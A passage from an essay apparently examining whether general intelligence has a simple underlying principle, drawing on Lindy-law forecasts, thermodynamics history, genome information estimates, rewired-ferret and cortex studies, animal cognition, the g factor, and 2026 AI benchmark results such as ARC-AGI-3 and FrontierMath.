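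He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that how long something has lasted is a guide to how much longer it will last. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last great advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. If we have just entered it, the nine years since the transformer are three quarters of the gap, and three years remain. In general, if the last advance was a years ago,

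P(the next comes within r years) = r / (a + r)

With a = 9, this gives 25% for 3 years, 50% for 9 and 75% for 27. These percentages depend on a, and so on which past advance one picks.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 38% |
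| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 14% |
| Turing's definition of computation (1936) | 90 | 30 years | 10% |

The three-year and five-year estimates are Alexander's. The last two rows apply the same rule but are not his estimates, and they show how much the choice of precedent matters. By this rule, another advance comparable to the transformer should come soon, but one comparable to the 1936 definition of computation may take decades. Even the 90 years is open to dispute, because in 1948 Claude Shannon gave an exact definition of information, which had been about as vague a notion as calculation. If that counts as an equal advance, only 78 years have passed, and the estimate falls from 30 years to 26.

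The rule also assumes that another breakthrough will eventually come. This is reasonable for network designs, because engineers have produced many, but whether a general principle of intelligence exists at all is in dispute. If the chance that it exists is one in three, the chance of finding it within 30 years falls from 25% to about 8%.

Alexander considers whether the next advance will be harder because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which roughly cancels this out, and that AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon contribute to it. He therefore treats the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait for the next advance. This supports his conclusion that needing a new paradigm is no reason to feel safe, but it doesn't make a general principle more likely, because a new paradigm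 could be one more useful design that nobody fully understands.

### Practice before theory

Engineers have often built useful machines before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of English mines by 1712, and James Watt patented his much better design in 1769. At the time, many scientists thought heat was a fluid. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who still believed in the fluid, worked out that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency that depends only on its temperatures. In modern terms it is

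1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26%, of its heat into work, and Watt's engines managed a few per cent. The limit is the same whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol, much as computability is the same whatever notation one uses. Carnot's principle came more than a century too late to help anyone invent the steam engine, but it told later engineers, including Rudolf Diesel, what to aim for.

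Tomaso Poggio and John Gabrieli, two neuroscientists at MIT, think AI is at a stage like that of electricity between 1800, when Alessandro Volta made the first battery, and 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell presented his theory of electromagnetism (*The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, 2026). In those years people built useful electrical devices without a full theory. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, one of AI Impacts' ten large jumps, dates from 1858. At a panel discussion held by CBMM, an MIT research centre, Poggio said that applications quite commonly come first, and that a theory then plays a basic role in further progress.

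Poggio and Gabrieli propose two principles. The first, "sparse compositionality", is the idea that the patterns worth learning consist of small parts, each of which depends on only a few things. Suppose an answer depends on 32 yes-or-no facts. A complete table of answers has 2^32 rows, more than 4 billion. But if one can find the answer by combining the facts in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, 31 tables of 4 rows each are enough, 124 rows in all. Poggio and Gabrieli argue that anything a computer can calculate efficiently has this kind of structure, and that deep networks work because they have it too. The second principle, "genericity", is more of a conjecture. It is roughly the idea that real problems contain useful hints from the start, so a network can improve by small steps without getting stuck.

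These proposals begin to answer the question that the no-free-lunch theorem raised, of which assumptions about the world make learning possible. But the first is so broad that it covers every efficient program, including many that nobody would call intelligent. And the comparison with Volta depends on a Maxwell coming later. Poggio and Gabrieli say that intelligence "must rest on fundamental principles", since evolution and engineers have both produced it and the two kinds must be related. But they might be related only as a bat and a helicopter are, through general laws of physics that leave nearly everything about the design open. Poggio and Gabrieli also want AI to move from alchemy to chemistry. The alchemists learned to distil acids and purify metals, and chemistry did follow, but it didn't include the method for making gold that many of them had sought.

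Turing's 1936 theory came before the electronic computer, so computing seems to be the opposite case, but people could design computers without the theory. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, though he never finished it, and Konrad Zuse built a programmable machine in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing of Turing's paper. The theory also contributed nothing to speed. ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. A leading AI chip of 2022 does around a thousand trillion simpler operations a second, some 200 billion times as many. The speedup came from the transistor, the integrated circuit and decades of better manufacturing, and it did not change which functions are computable.

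Better algorithms also came later. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits a signal into its frequencies. For a million measurements, it needs about 20 million steps instead of the trillion the obvious method needs.

If a principle of intelligence took the same course, a long period of engineering would follow its discovery. Byrnes and Alexander both expect a much shorter period, because the hardware already exists. Alexander notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. A company that found a new method in 2030 could immediately try it on computers big enough to train a network the size of a human brain.

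## What brains and evolution show

The human brain is the only system that nearly everyone accepts as generally intelligent, though LeCun does not. It is also the basis of Byrnes's strongest argument for a simple algorithm. Biologists can examine both the brain and the inherited instructions for building it, so this evidence is more direct than any analogy with computers or physics.

### How much design fits in a genome

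A brain looks hopelessly complicated if one counts its parts. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen puts the total at around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. A description with ten numbers for each connection would take some 70 quadrillion bits. But nobody inherits a description like that. Parents pass on DNA, and Nielsen estimates how much of it could account for the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's:

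1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, out of roughly 3 billion.
2. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to specify, so the difference comes to 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.

The description of the wiring is longer than this by a factor of

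70,000,000,000,000,000 / 125,000,000 = 560,000,000

The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. It can only provide a general plan and leave the details to growth and learning.

The argument is sound so far, but the figure is a high upper limit on inherited design. English carries about one bit per letter, so 125 million bits correspond to about 25 million words, some 30 times the length of the King James Bible. That would be enough for 5,000 separate mechanisms with 5,000 words of instructions each, which leaves plenty of room for Minsky's view of the mind.

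The limit also applies only to the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. The instructions for the whole brain could use any of the genome's 6 billion bits. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may be mostly in what the two species share, though he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the difference.

The useful part of the difference may be far smaller than 125 million bits. About half the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, and most have no known effect. In 1995 Robert Worden tried to calculate how much information natural selection could have added to the design of the human brain since our split from chimpanzees. If half of each generation fails to reproduce, selection is like answering one yes-or-no question per generation about which genes are better. Most of the answers concern things other than the brain, such as resistance to disease. Worden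 concluded that selection could have added at most about 5 kilobytes to the brain's design, which is 40,000 bits, or about 8,000 words by Nielsen's conversion. His limit is disputable, because David MacKay later showed that information can build up much faster in a model with sexual reproduction. Even if Worden is right, 8,000 words could describe one elegant idea or a few dozen unrelated adjustments to an ape's brain.

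### The rewired ferrets

A brain built from a general plan might use the same plan everywhere, and Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT carried out the best-known test of this. Signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, while signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through a different relay. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut the auditory relay's usual input and removed one of the places where fibres from the eyes normally end, but did not touch the cortex. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

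In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles. In places, patches for all the angles meet at a point, like the blades of a pinwheel. Once the ferrets were grown, the researchers showed them striped patterns at various angles and recorded which parts of the cortex became active. They compared six rewired animals with eleven normal ones, though most measurements used only three or four of each.

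Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded as selectively to particular angles as neurons in a normal visual cortex. They also formed a map with pinwheels, but Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization". The map had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. The long connections within the cortex had also changed, to a pattern somewhere between the normal auditory and visual ones.

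A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the animals to go left when they saw a light with the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. They should have gone right if activity in the auditory cortex always seems like sound. The ferrets could still detect the light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay. They largely lost this ability after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex too, although they could still detect sounds.

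Ferrets whose auditory cortex received visual input saw worse than normal ferrets, and *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* reports that two philosophers therefore denied that the auditory cortex had taken over the same function as visual cortex. New input also did not change everything it reached, since the auditory relay kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*. Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* therefore goes too far when it infers that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data.

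Makin and Krakauer (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They point out that the behavioural test did not show that the new map was useful, because detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles. They think the auditory cortex may have applied an operation it already performed, detecting a signal, to an unusual input. The auditory and visual cortex have much the same basic circuit, and it is an open question whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, where the circuit is different.

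Their explanation is compatible with a common principle. If hearing and vision already use the same operation, at least in the areas where the senses first reach the cortex, that operation is a modest common principle. But the experiment can't identify what the areas share. Cannell himself notes that many different learning algorithms develop similar detectors when trained on suitable images. An auditory cortex with its own learning algorithm might therefore have produced much the same map.

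### One procedure for the whole cortex

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex does the same thing. Areas for hearing, touch and movement look much alike under a microscope, so he suggested that they differ mainly in what they are connected to. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned neuroscientist, popularised the idea. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he describes the cortex as about 150,000 columns, each the size of a small grain of rice. These are larger than the 100 million units that Byrnes counts. He says each column learns its own model of the world by predicting what it will sense next as the body moves. When someone looks at a water bottle, thousands of columns make guesses from different evidence and settle on an answer by something like a vote.

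Cannell extends the idea to the whole mind. He thinks people inherit a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learn everything else. Repetition explains how a short genome can build a large cortex. The main visual area has around 200 million neurons, but if they form a repeating pattern, the instructions for building it don't have to be longer than those for a much smaller area.

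The main evidence against a uniform cortex is that each area has the same job and nearly the same position in everyone. Cannell admits that this seems to favour Tooby's rival view that the brain is a collection of specialised programs. A uniform cortex could still divide up the work in this way, because the nerves from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in everyone. Experiments on the areas that respond to faces support both sides. When Harvard researchers raised monkeys without letting them see a face, the monkeys did not develop the usual face areas, which suggests that experience creates them. But in people blind from birth, touching a model of a face activates a region in about the usual place for face recognition, which suggests that connections formed before any visual experience determine its location.

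The areas are also less alike than Mountcastle's proposal suggests. Their layers differ in thickness, and motor cortex has hardly any of the fourth layer, where sensory areas receive most of their input. In monkeys, a typical large neuron in the prefrontal cortex has more than ten times as many points for receiving signals as one in the main visual area. These differences could be different settings of one procedure, like layers of different sizes in one neural network, but nobody has shown that they are.

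Makin and Krakauer say that babies who have strokes often recover poorly and that most have lifelong disabilities. If any part of the cortex could learn any job, these babies should recover well, since they have plenty of healthy tissue and years to train it. Language is a partial exception, because the right side of a baby's brain can often take over when a stroke damages the left, but the right side takes part in language in healthy people too. Blind people who navigate by echoes use their "visual" cortex to do it, which Cannell takes as support for his view. Makin and Krakauer reply that such effects occur mostly in higher visual areas, some of which may also respond to touch or sound in sighted people.

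The cortex also depends on other structures that learn differently. In 1953 surgeons removed both of Henry Molaison's hippocampi, curled structures beneath the cortex, to treat his epilepsy. As Agüera y Arcas recounts, he could still hold a conversation and remember most of his earlier life, but he formed almost no new memories between the surgery and his death in 2008. One popular theory is that the hippocampus records an event immediately and replays it during sleep, so that the cortex can learn from it slowly. The basal ganglia, which evolved long before the cortex, learn from rewards which actions to choose.

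In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) start out with nothing useful in them and learn everything useful during life. The brainstem and hypothalamus have built-in circuits and steer this learning, for example by making some things feel good and others bad. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists would agree. On this view, the brain has a few learning procedures and a lot of specialised circuitry for directing them.

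Biologists can now check part of this by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells and sorting the cells into types. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* found the most types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* reports that cell types in the mouse cortex are spread over wide areas, while those in the hypothalamus and midbrain tend to be confined to small ones. Byrnes's division roughly predicts this, since a general learner can reuse the same cell types, but a built-in reflex may need its own.

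Other atlas results fit less well. The mouse cortex has fewer cell types than the midbrain, but its types differ more from one another. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* reports that in marmosets, which are small monkeys, a neuron's identity also depends on where it is. The atlases can't settle the dispute, because a list of cell types is only a list of components. The same components can be wired into different circuits, and even identical circuits can run different programs, as they do in computers.

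Marblestone suggests in *A lightly-edited email conversation* (2016) that asking which learning rules the brain has may matter more than asking what each area computes. He was then considering two possibilities, that a short list of different computations could serve as a sketch of the brain's architecture and that the brain has at least one very powerful learning algorithm. Both could be true, since one rule could produce many different computations if different areas started with different wiring and learned from different signals.

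*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) proposes the newest candidate for the rule. In his account, circuits between the cortex and the thalamus first predict what is about to happen, then a moment later signal what actually happened. The change in activity between the two moments reflects the error in the prediction, and the connections adjust to reduce it. O'Reilly says no other theory is at once powerful enough, possible with known circuits and detailed down to the chemistry. The claim is new, and one of his conditions is that the algorithm must be known to scale to human-level intelligence, which is disputed. A simulation of these circuits that learned most of what a cortex learns would be convincing evidence.

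### What changed after the chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only 5 to 7 million years ago. Deutsch and Byrnes treat this as evidence that the difference between the two species is simple. It is good evidence that few new parts evolved, because complicated machinery takes many steps to evolve, as Yudkowsky's argument about the eye implies. But, as one of Deutsch's readers objected, it is little evidence about the parts the two species share, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

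One explanation is that humans have a larger version of the same brain. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and its cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, compared with perhaps 6 or 7 billion in a chimpanzee's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed the counting method behind such figures, found that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain that size. The genetic change could have been small, because each extra round of division among the cells that produce neurons doubles the number of neurons, and tripling that number would take about 1.6 extra rounds (log₂ 3).

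If this is right, the history of the human brain resembles scaling. But more neurons can't be enough on their own, since long-finned pilot whales seem to have about 37 billion in the cortex, more than twice as many as people. Neanderthals also had larger brains than modern humans, and Agüera y Arcas notes that the human brain appears to have shrunk in recent millennia, when people were achieving more than ever. One participant in the online discussion *The human neocortical algorithm probably wouldn't work very well* thinks human intelligence needs a great many columns, suitable connections between regions from the start, and signals from outside the cortex, such as those that mark speech as worth attending to. The algorithm might be simple and still produce little intelligence in a brain the size of a rat's.

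### Crows and octopuses

Intelligence in distantly related animals is another kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 320 million years ago, and neither it nor its early descendants had anything like a human cortex. Yet in 2002, Oxford researchers reported that a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows of her species were later found to bend twigs in much the same way, so her hook may have been less inventive than it first seemed. Still, crows solve many problems about as well as apes do. They have no six-layered cortex, but a raven's brain, which weighs about 14 grams, has more than a billion neurons in its forebrain.

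Octopuses are much more distant relatives, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably lived more than 550 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. They can learn to open jars and remember which objects brought food. Their main learning centre, the vertical lobe, receives signals from about 1.8 million neurons, spreads them over 25 million tiny ones and gathers the results in about 65,000 large ones. Spreading signals out makes similar situations easier to tell apart, so the animal can learn a different response to each. Insect learning centres and the vertebrate cerebellum have a similar arrangement. Byrnes considers it a sign of learning from scratch, because it appears to scramble the signals at random, so no inherited circuit could be set up in advance to interpret them.

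When distantly related animals evolve similar designs, the problem they face probably favours those designs. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with lenses because light obeys the same laws for both. Their learning circuits are also similar, which suggests that learning has some general principles too. But the octopus's vertical lobe, which is involved in learning, strengthens its connections by a different chemical process from the best-known one in mammals, and crows lack the layers that theories of the cortex try to explain. Any principles these animals share must therefore be more abstract than a particular circuit.

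The evidence from crows and octopuses is also free of a bias that affects arguments from human evolution, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012. Anyone who asks how easily human-level intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This would be true even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, so our own existence is weak evidence about the odds. But we could have asked the question even if clever crows and octopuses had never evolved, so their existence is real evidence that complex learning is fairly easy for evolution to find. Designs that are easy to find are also more likely to be simple. However, this evidence covers only what crows and octopuses can do, which doesn't include human abilities such as algebra.

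### Success through culture

Humans may owe their success less to a better way of thinking than to learning from one another. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently without the full preparation that makes it safe as a staple food. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that individuals are not especially good at working out how to survive on their own. In his view, humans dominate the planet because they learn from each other so well that each generation can add to what earlier ones knew.

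A small improvement in copying can make a large difference. Suppose a group invents 5 useful techniques in each generation, and each existing technique has a probability f of reaching the next generation. The stock of techniques then settles at the point where gains balance losses:

stock = 5 / (1 − f)

If the group loses half its techniques each generation, it ends up with 10. If it loses one in ten, it ends up with 50, and if it loses one in a hundred, 500. The third group is no more inventive than the first, but after a few hundred generations its members would look like a different kind of being. So a vast gap between humans and chimpanzees doesn't require a vast difference between their brains, or a new algorithm.

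In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of problems to about 100 two-year-old children and 100 chimpanzees. The two groups did equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause and effect. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. This is what Henrich's theory predicts, but children pull ahead in physical reasoning only when they are older, and this could be because of culture or because their brains are still maturing at two.

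The cultural explanation limits what the genome calculation can show, because much of what makes an adult capable is in languages, habits and books, not in the 125 million bits. Byrnes's example of flying to the moon therefore shows what a great many brains can do after thousands of years of collecting knowledge. But culture can't be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to read novels, and someone had to think of each technique before anyone could copy it. A brain that can learn chess, algebra and surgery, none of which it evolved for, must learn in a very general way, much as Valiant's educable systems do. Culture reduces how inventive each brain needs to be, but it doesn't explain why human learning is so general.

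### The general factor in test scores

The factor *g*, which came up in Pinker's debate with Aaronson, gives psychologists a separate reason to suspect that intelligence is one thing. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single general cause explained why schoolchildren's results in different subjects were correlated. Thousands of later studies have confirmed such correlations, and *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a varied set of tests.

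But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without any general cause. Suppose the mind has N separate abilities, all independent, so that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random share of them, and the score is the sum of the abilities it uses. If one test uses a share p and another a share q, they have pqN abilities in common on average. The scores vary in proportion to pN and qN, so with many abilities the correlation comes out at about

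pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

For example, suppose a mind has 100 abilities, none of them general. If each test uses half of them, two tests have about 25 in common, and their correlation is 25/√(50 × 50) = 0.5.

The model also reproduces the pattern that persuaded Spearman. If one general factor caused all the correlations, each test would have a number for how strongly it depends on *g*, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their numbers. In Thomson's model, that number is the square root of the share of abilities the test uses. Tests that use 81%, 64% and 49% of the abilities have the numbers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the first two correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the last two at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A statistician would find a perfect general factor in these scores. Since a single cause would fit the same figures, the correlations alone can't show whether Spearman or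 Thomson was right.

Pinker made a similar point with his overall rating for cars. A deeper difficulty is that correlations between tests concern differences between people, while a general principle of intelligence would probably be something all healthy people have. Running requires a heart, but having one explains none of the differences in runners' times, because they all have one. Similarly, if every human brain ran exactly the same learning algorithm, the algorithm would contribute nothing to *g*, however much of human intelligence depended on it.

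## What AI systems show

Engineers can come close to building a language model that lacks one ability, an experiment nobody can run on schoolchildren to settle Thomson's dispute with Spearman. They know how they trained the model, can train another with one thing changed, and can record everything that happens inside it. Language models also provide a test of the three views about a general principle, because several people who hold those views predicted what such models would not do.

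### Unfamiliar games

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems pick up new skills, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The best AI model at the time scored 0.50%.

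Six months later OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9%, obtained with a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. With that harness, the model has to choose what to write in its notes and then rely on them. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condense it when it gets long.

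With the Standard harness, Astra is in much the same position as Turing's forgetful clerk, who can compute anything computable using only written notes. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 36 points higher with the better memory. A theory of intelligence has to account for that difference, even though a theory of computability can ignore it.

A player who needs fewer actions has learned a game from less experience. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. The result counts against Sutskever's claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least in small games. But Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, enough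 to pay for some 2,000 attempts by people at ARC Prize's rates.

Ruthenis suggested in 2023 that language models cannot make new procedures when their old ones fail. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. It began one maze-like game with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat, one that modelled moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. This looks very much like making new procedures. Ruthenis could answer that mazes and patrols are common in video games, so Astra had probably seen thousands of examples in training. He said in advance that success at a new game would be inconclusive for this reason. But the more kinds of new game a model can learn, the less it matters in practice whether it is making new procedures or reusing old ones.

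ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses FrontierMath Tier 4 to test skill in research mathematics. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test has 43 problems, and the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. A model taking the test can reason at length and run Python programs. It must submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, so that Epoch can grade it automatically.

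OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%, and the Japanese news site ASCII.jp gives it as 97.6%. Epoch has published two of the 43 problems and normally tests models on the other 41, so this would be 40 right answers. Later in September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026) that Astra had solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch had declared the test saturated, or too easy to tell the best models apart.

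OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems and solutions, which could give its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* tests for this advantage in GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had seen (25%) and 11 of the 20 it had not (55%). The numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers. The test doesn't cover Astra, a later model.

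Someone had already solved every FrontierMath problem, since otherwise Epoch could not grade the answers. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of ten problems that nobody had solved before an internal version of Astra did. One result limits how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at an earlier model's prices. Astra wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Mowshowitz adds that two existing models have since proved one of the ten results, and that the main barrier is often asking the right question.

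These proofs are a good test of Deutsch's argument that nobody can specify the correct output of a program that creates new knowledge. Nobody could have listed the proofs in advance, but a computer could check them once they existed. Deutsch could fairly reply that a proof isn't necessarily an explanation, and that people chose the problems. Choosing a fruitful problem is a large part of research, and no program can check whether someone has done it well. Mathematicians still have many problems to offer. Epoch AI has based a new benchmark on Paul Erdős's problems, and 652 of the 1,217 in the standard catalogue remain unsolved.

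### Research that no program can grade

AI agents have done much worse on open questions in their own field. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers from Princeton and elsewhere, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and the agents used models older than Astra.

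Astra's results are mixed even on ordinary tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, found that Astra led a benchmark of business workflows with a score of 69%. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in the same company's tests, Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Both models scored 61 on the company's overall index. On a revised version of the index that month, Astra tied for first place. An AI's rank therefore depends on how one combines the tests, which is a practical form of the problem Leike and Hutter found in choosing a reference machine.

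The figures that AI companies publish also need some caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five numbers had changed, including a competitor's FrontierMath score, which fell from 87.8% to 78%.

### Learning from little data, and after release

A language model learns in two ways. During training, developers slowly adjust its connections using an enormous amount of text. During use, its connections normally stay the same, and it works with whatever is in its instructions, notes and stored reasoning. Astra learned quickly during use on ARC-AGI-3.

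Training a language model still takes far more data than a child needs. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, roughly 360,000 times less. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see and touch things and start with a brain that evolution has prepared, and because Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages and far more facts than any child knows.

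Getting a model to learn permanently after training is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Most jobs require people to retain what they have learned while learning new things, so this is a better example of Sutskever's complaint than the games are.

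### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on it as the model with which AGI was created. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Others had made the same claim about earlier models. In February 2026, Nature published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument, which goes roughly like this:

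1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. There is no exact boundary, but there are clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models perform at an expert level on many kinds of task, which is more evidence than we usually ask of a person.
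5. So some AI systems have general intelligence.

The commentary responds to the objection that models need too much data by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. This is true of chess masters, but it answers the objection only if intelligence consists of what a system can already do. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. Elisa Freschi also objected, in the discussion on the website, that a child learns from so much less data than a model that the child must be recognising patterns in a different way.

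The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the definition. He wrote that a huge table listing a good reply to every possible message could, in principle, pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks we are right to infer intelligence from people's answers because we know they have brains like ours, which we don't know about a language model.

Nobody could build his table. If a conversation has 1,000 characters and each can be any of 30, there are 30^1000 possible conversations, or about 10^1477, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. A machine that fits in a building and handles a wide range of new conversations must therefore be using patterns that those conversations share. Maudlin says that the table's size doesn't matter, and he is right about the definition, because the table shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour alone.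 But he also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questioned the commentary's assumption that Turing would have said humans have general intelligence. He sees no sign that Turing would have applied his idea of universality to intelligence. A universal machine is usually much slower than the machine it imitates, so if intelligence includes responding in time, the universal machine may also be much less intelligent.

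Even if the commentary is right, it is little evidence of whether intelligence has a general principle. Its argument is based on what the systems can do, and would be just as strong if they worked by thousands of separate tricks.

### How the predictions stand

| Who | What they expected | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooby | More transistors will not produce general intelligence | One model plays new games, proves theorems and does office work |
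| Pinker | Better gadgets for particular jobs, no "wonder algorithm" | The same model does many jobs, though unevenly |
| Sutton | General methods that use more computation will win, and systems that learn from experience will overtake language models | The general methods are still winning, and language models now learn partly by trial and reward |
| Sutskever | More scale will help but not transform what models can do | Models improved a great deal, but OpenAI credits new research as well as scale |
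| Ruthenis | Language models adapt only in ways their training prepared | Astra's success at new games counts against this but doesn't refute it |
| Byrnes | A language model will never build a billion-dollar company unaided | No one has shown that one can |
| Deutsch | Language models are heading almost directly away from AGI | No score would change his mind, since he is waiting for a published theory |

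Tooby and Pinker, who deny that there is a single principle, made the riskiest predictions, and theirs have held up worst. Pinker may still be right that the best driving program doesn't need to be good at babysitting, but companies have found it worthwhile to put very different abilities into one system. Sutton's predictions have held up best, though his second has become hard to assess, because a language model that practises on mathematics problems and gets a reward for right answers is learning from experience but starts with what it learned by imitating people.

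### Three ways to read the results

On one reading, the results show that the principle is learning at scale. A simple method, applied to enough data with enough computing power, produced abilities that nobody designed one by one. This reading is close to Sutton's bitter lesson, except that Sutton doesn't think imitating text is the right kind of learning. If the reading is correct, the same methods should eventually work for open-ended research and other jobs where no program can check the answer.

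Someone who agrees with Minsky could say that the ability came without any principle. Developers collected text about every subject, paid experts to write examples, built practice tasks for programming and mathematics, and added memory and tools. On this account, a model is good at many things because people worked on many different skills. It should keep improving wherever developers supply suitable tasks, but each new occupation should need separate effort. For example, training a model to run a restaurant might require restaurant records and a simulated restaurant to practise in, and training it to run a hotel would mean doing most of this again.

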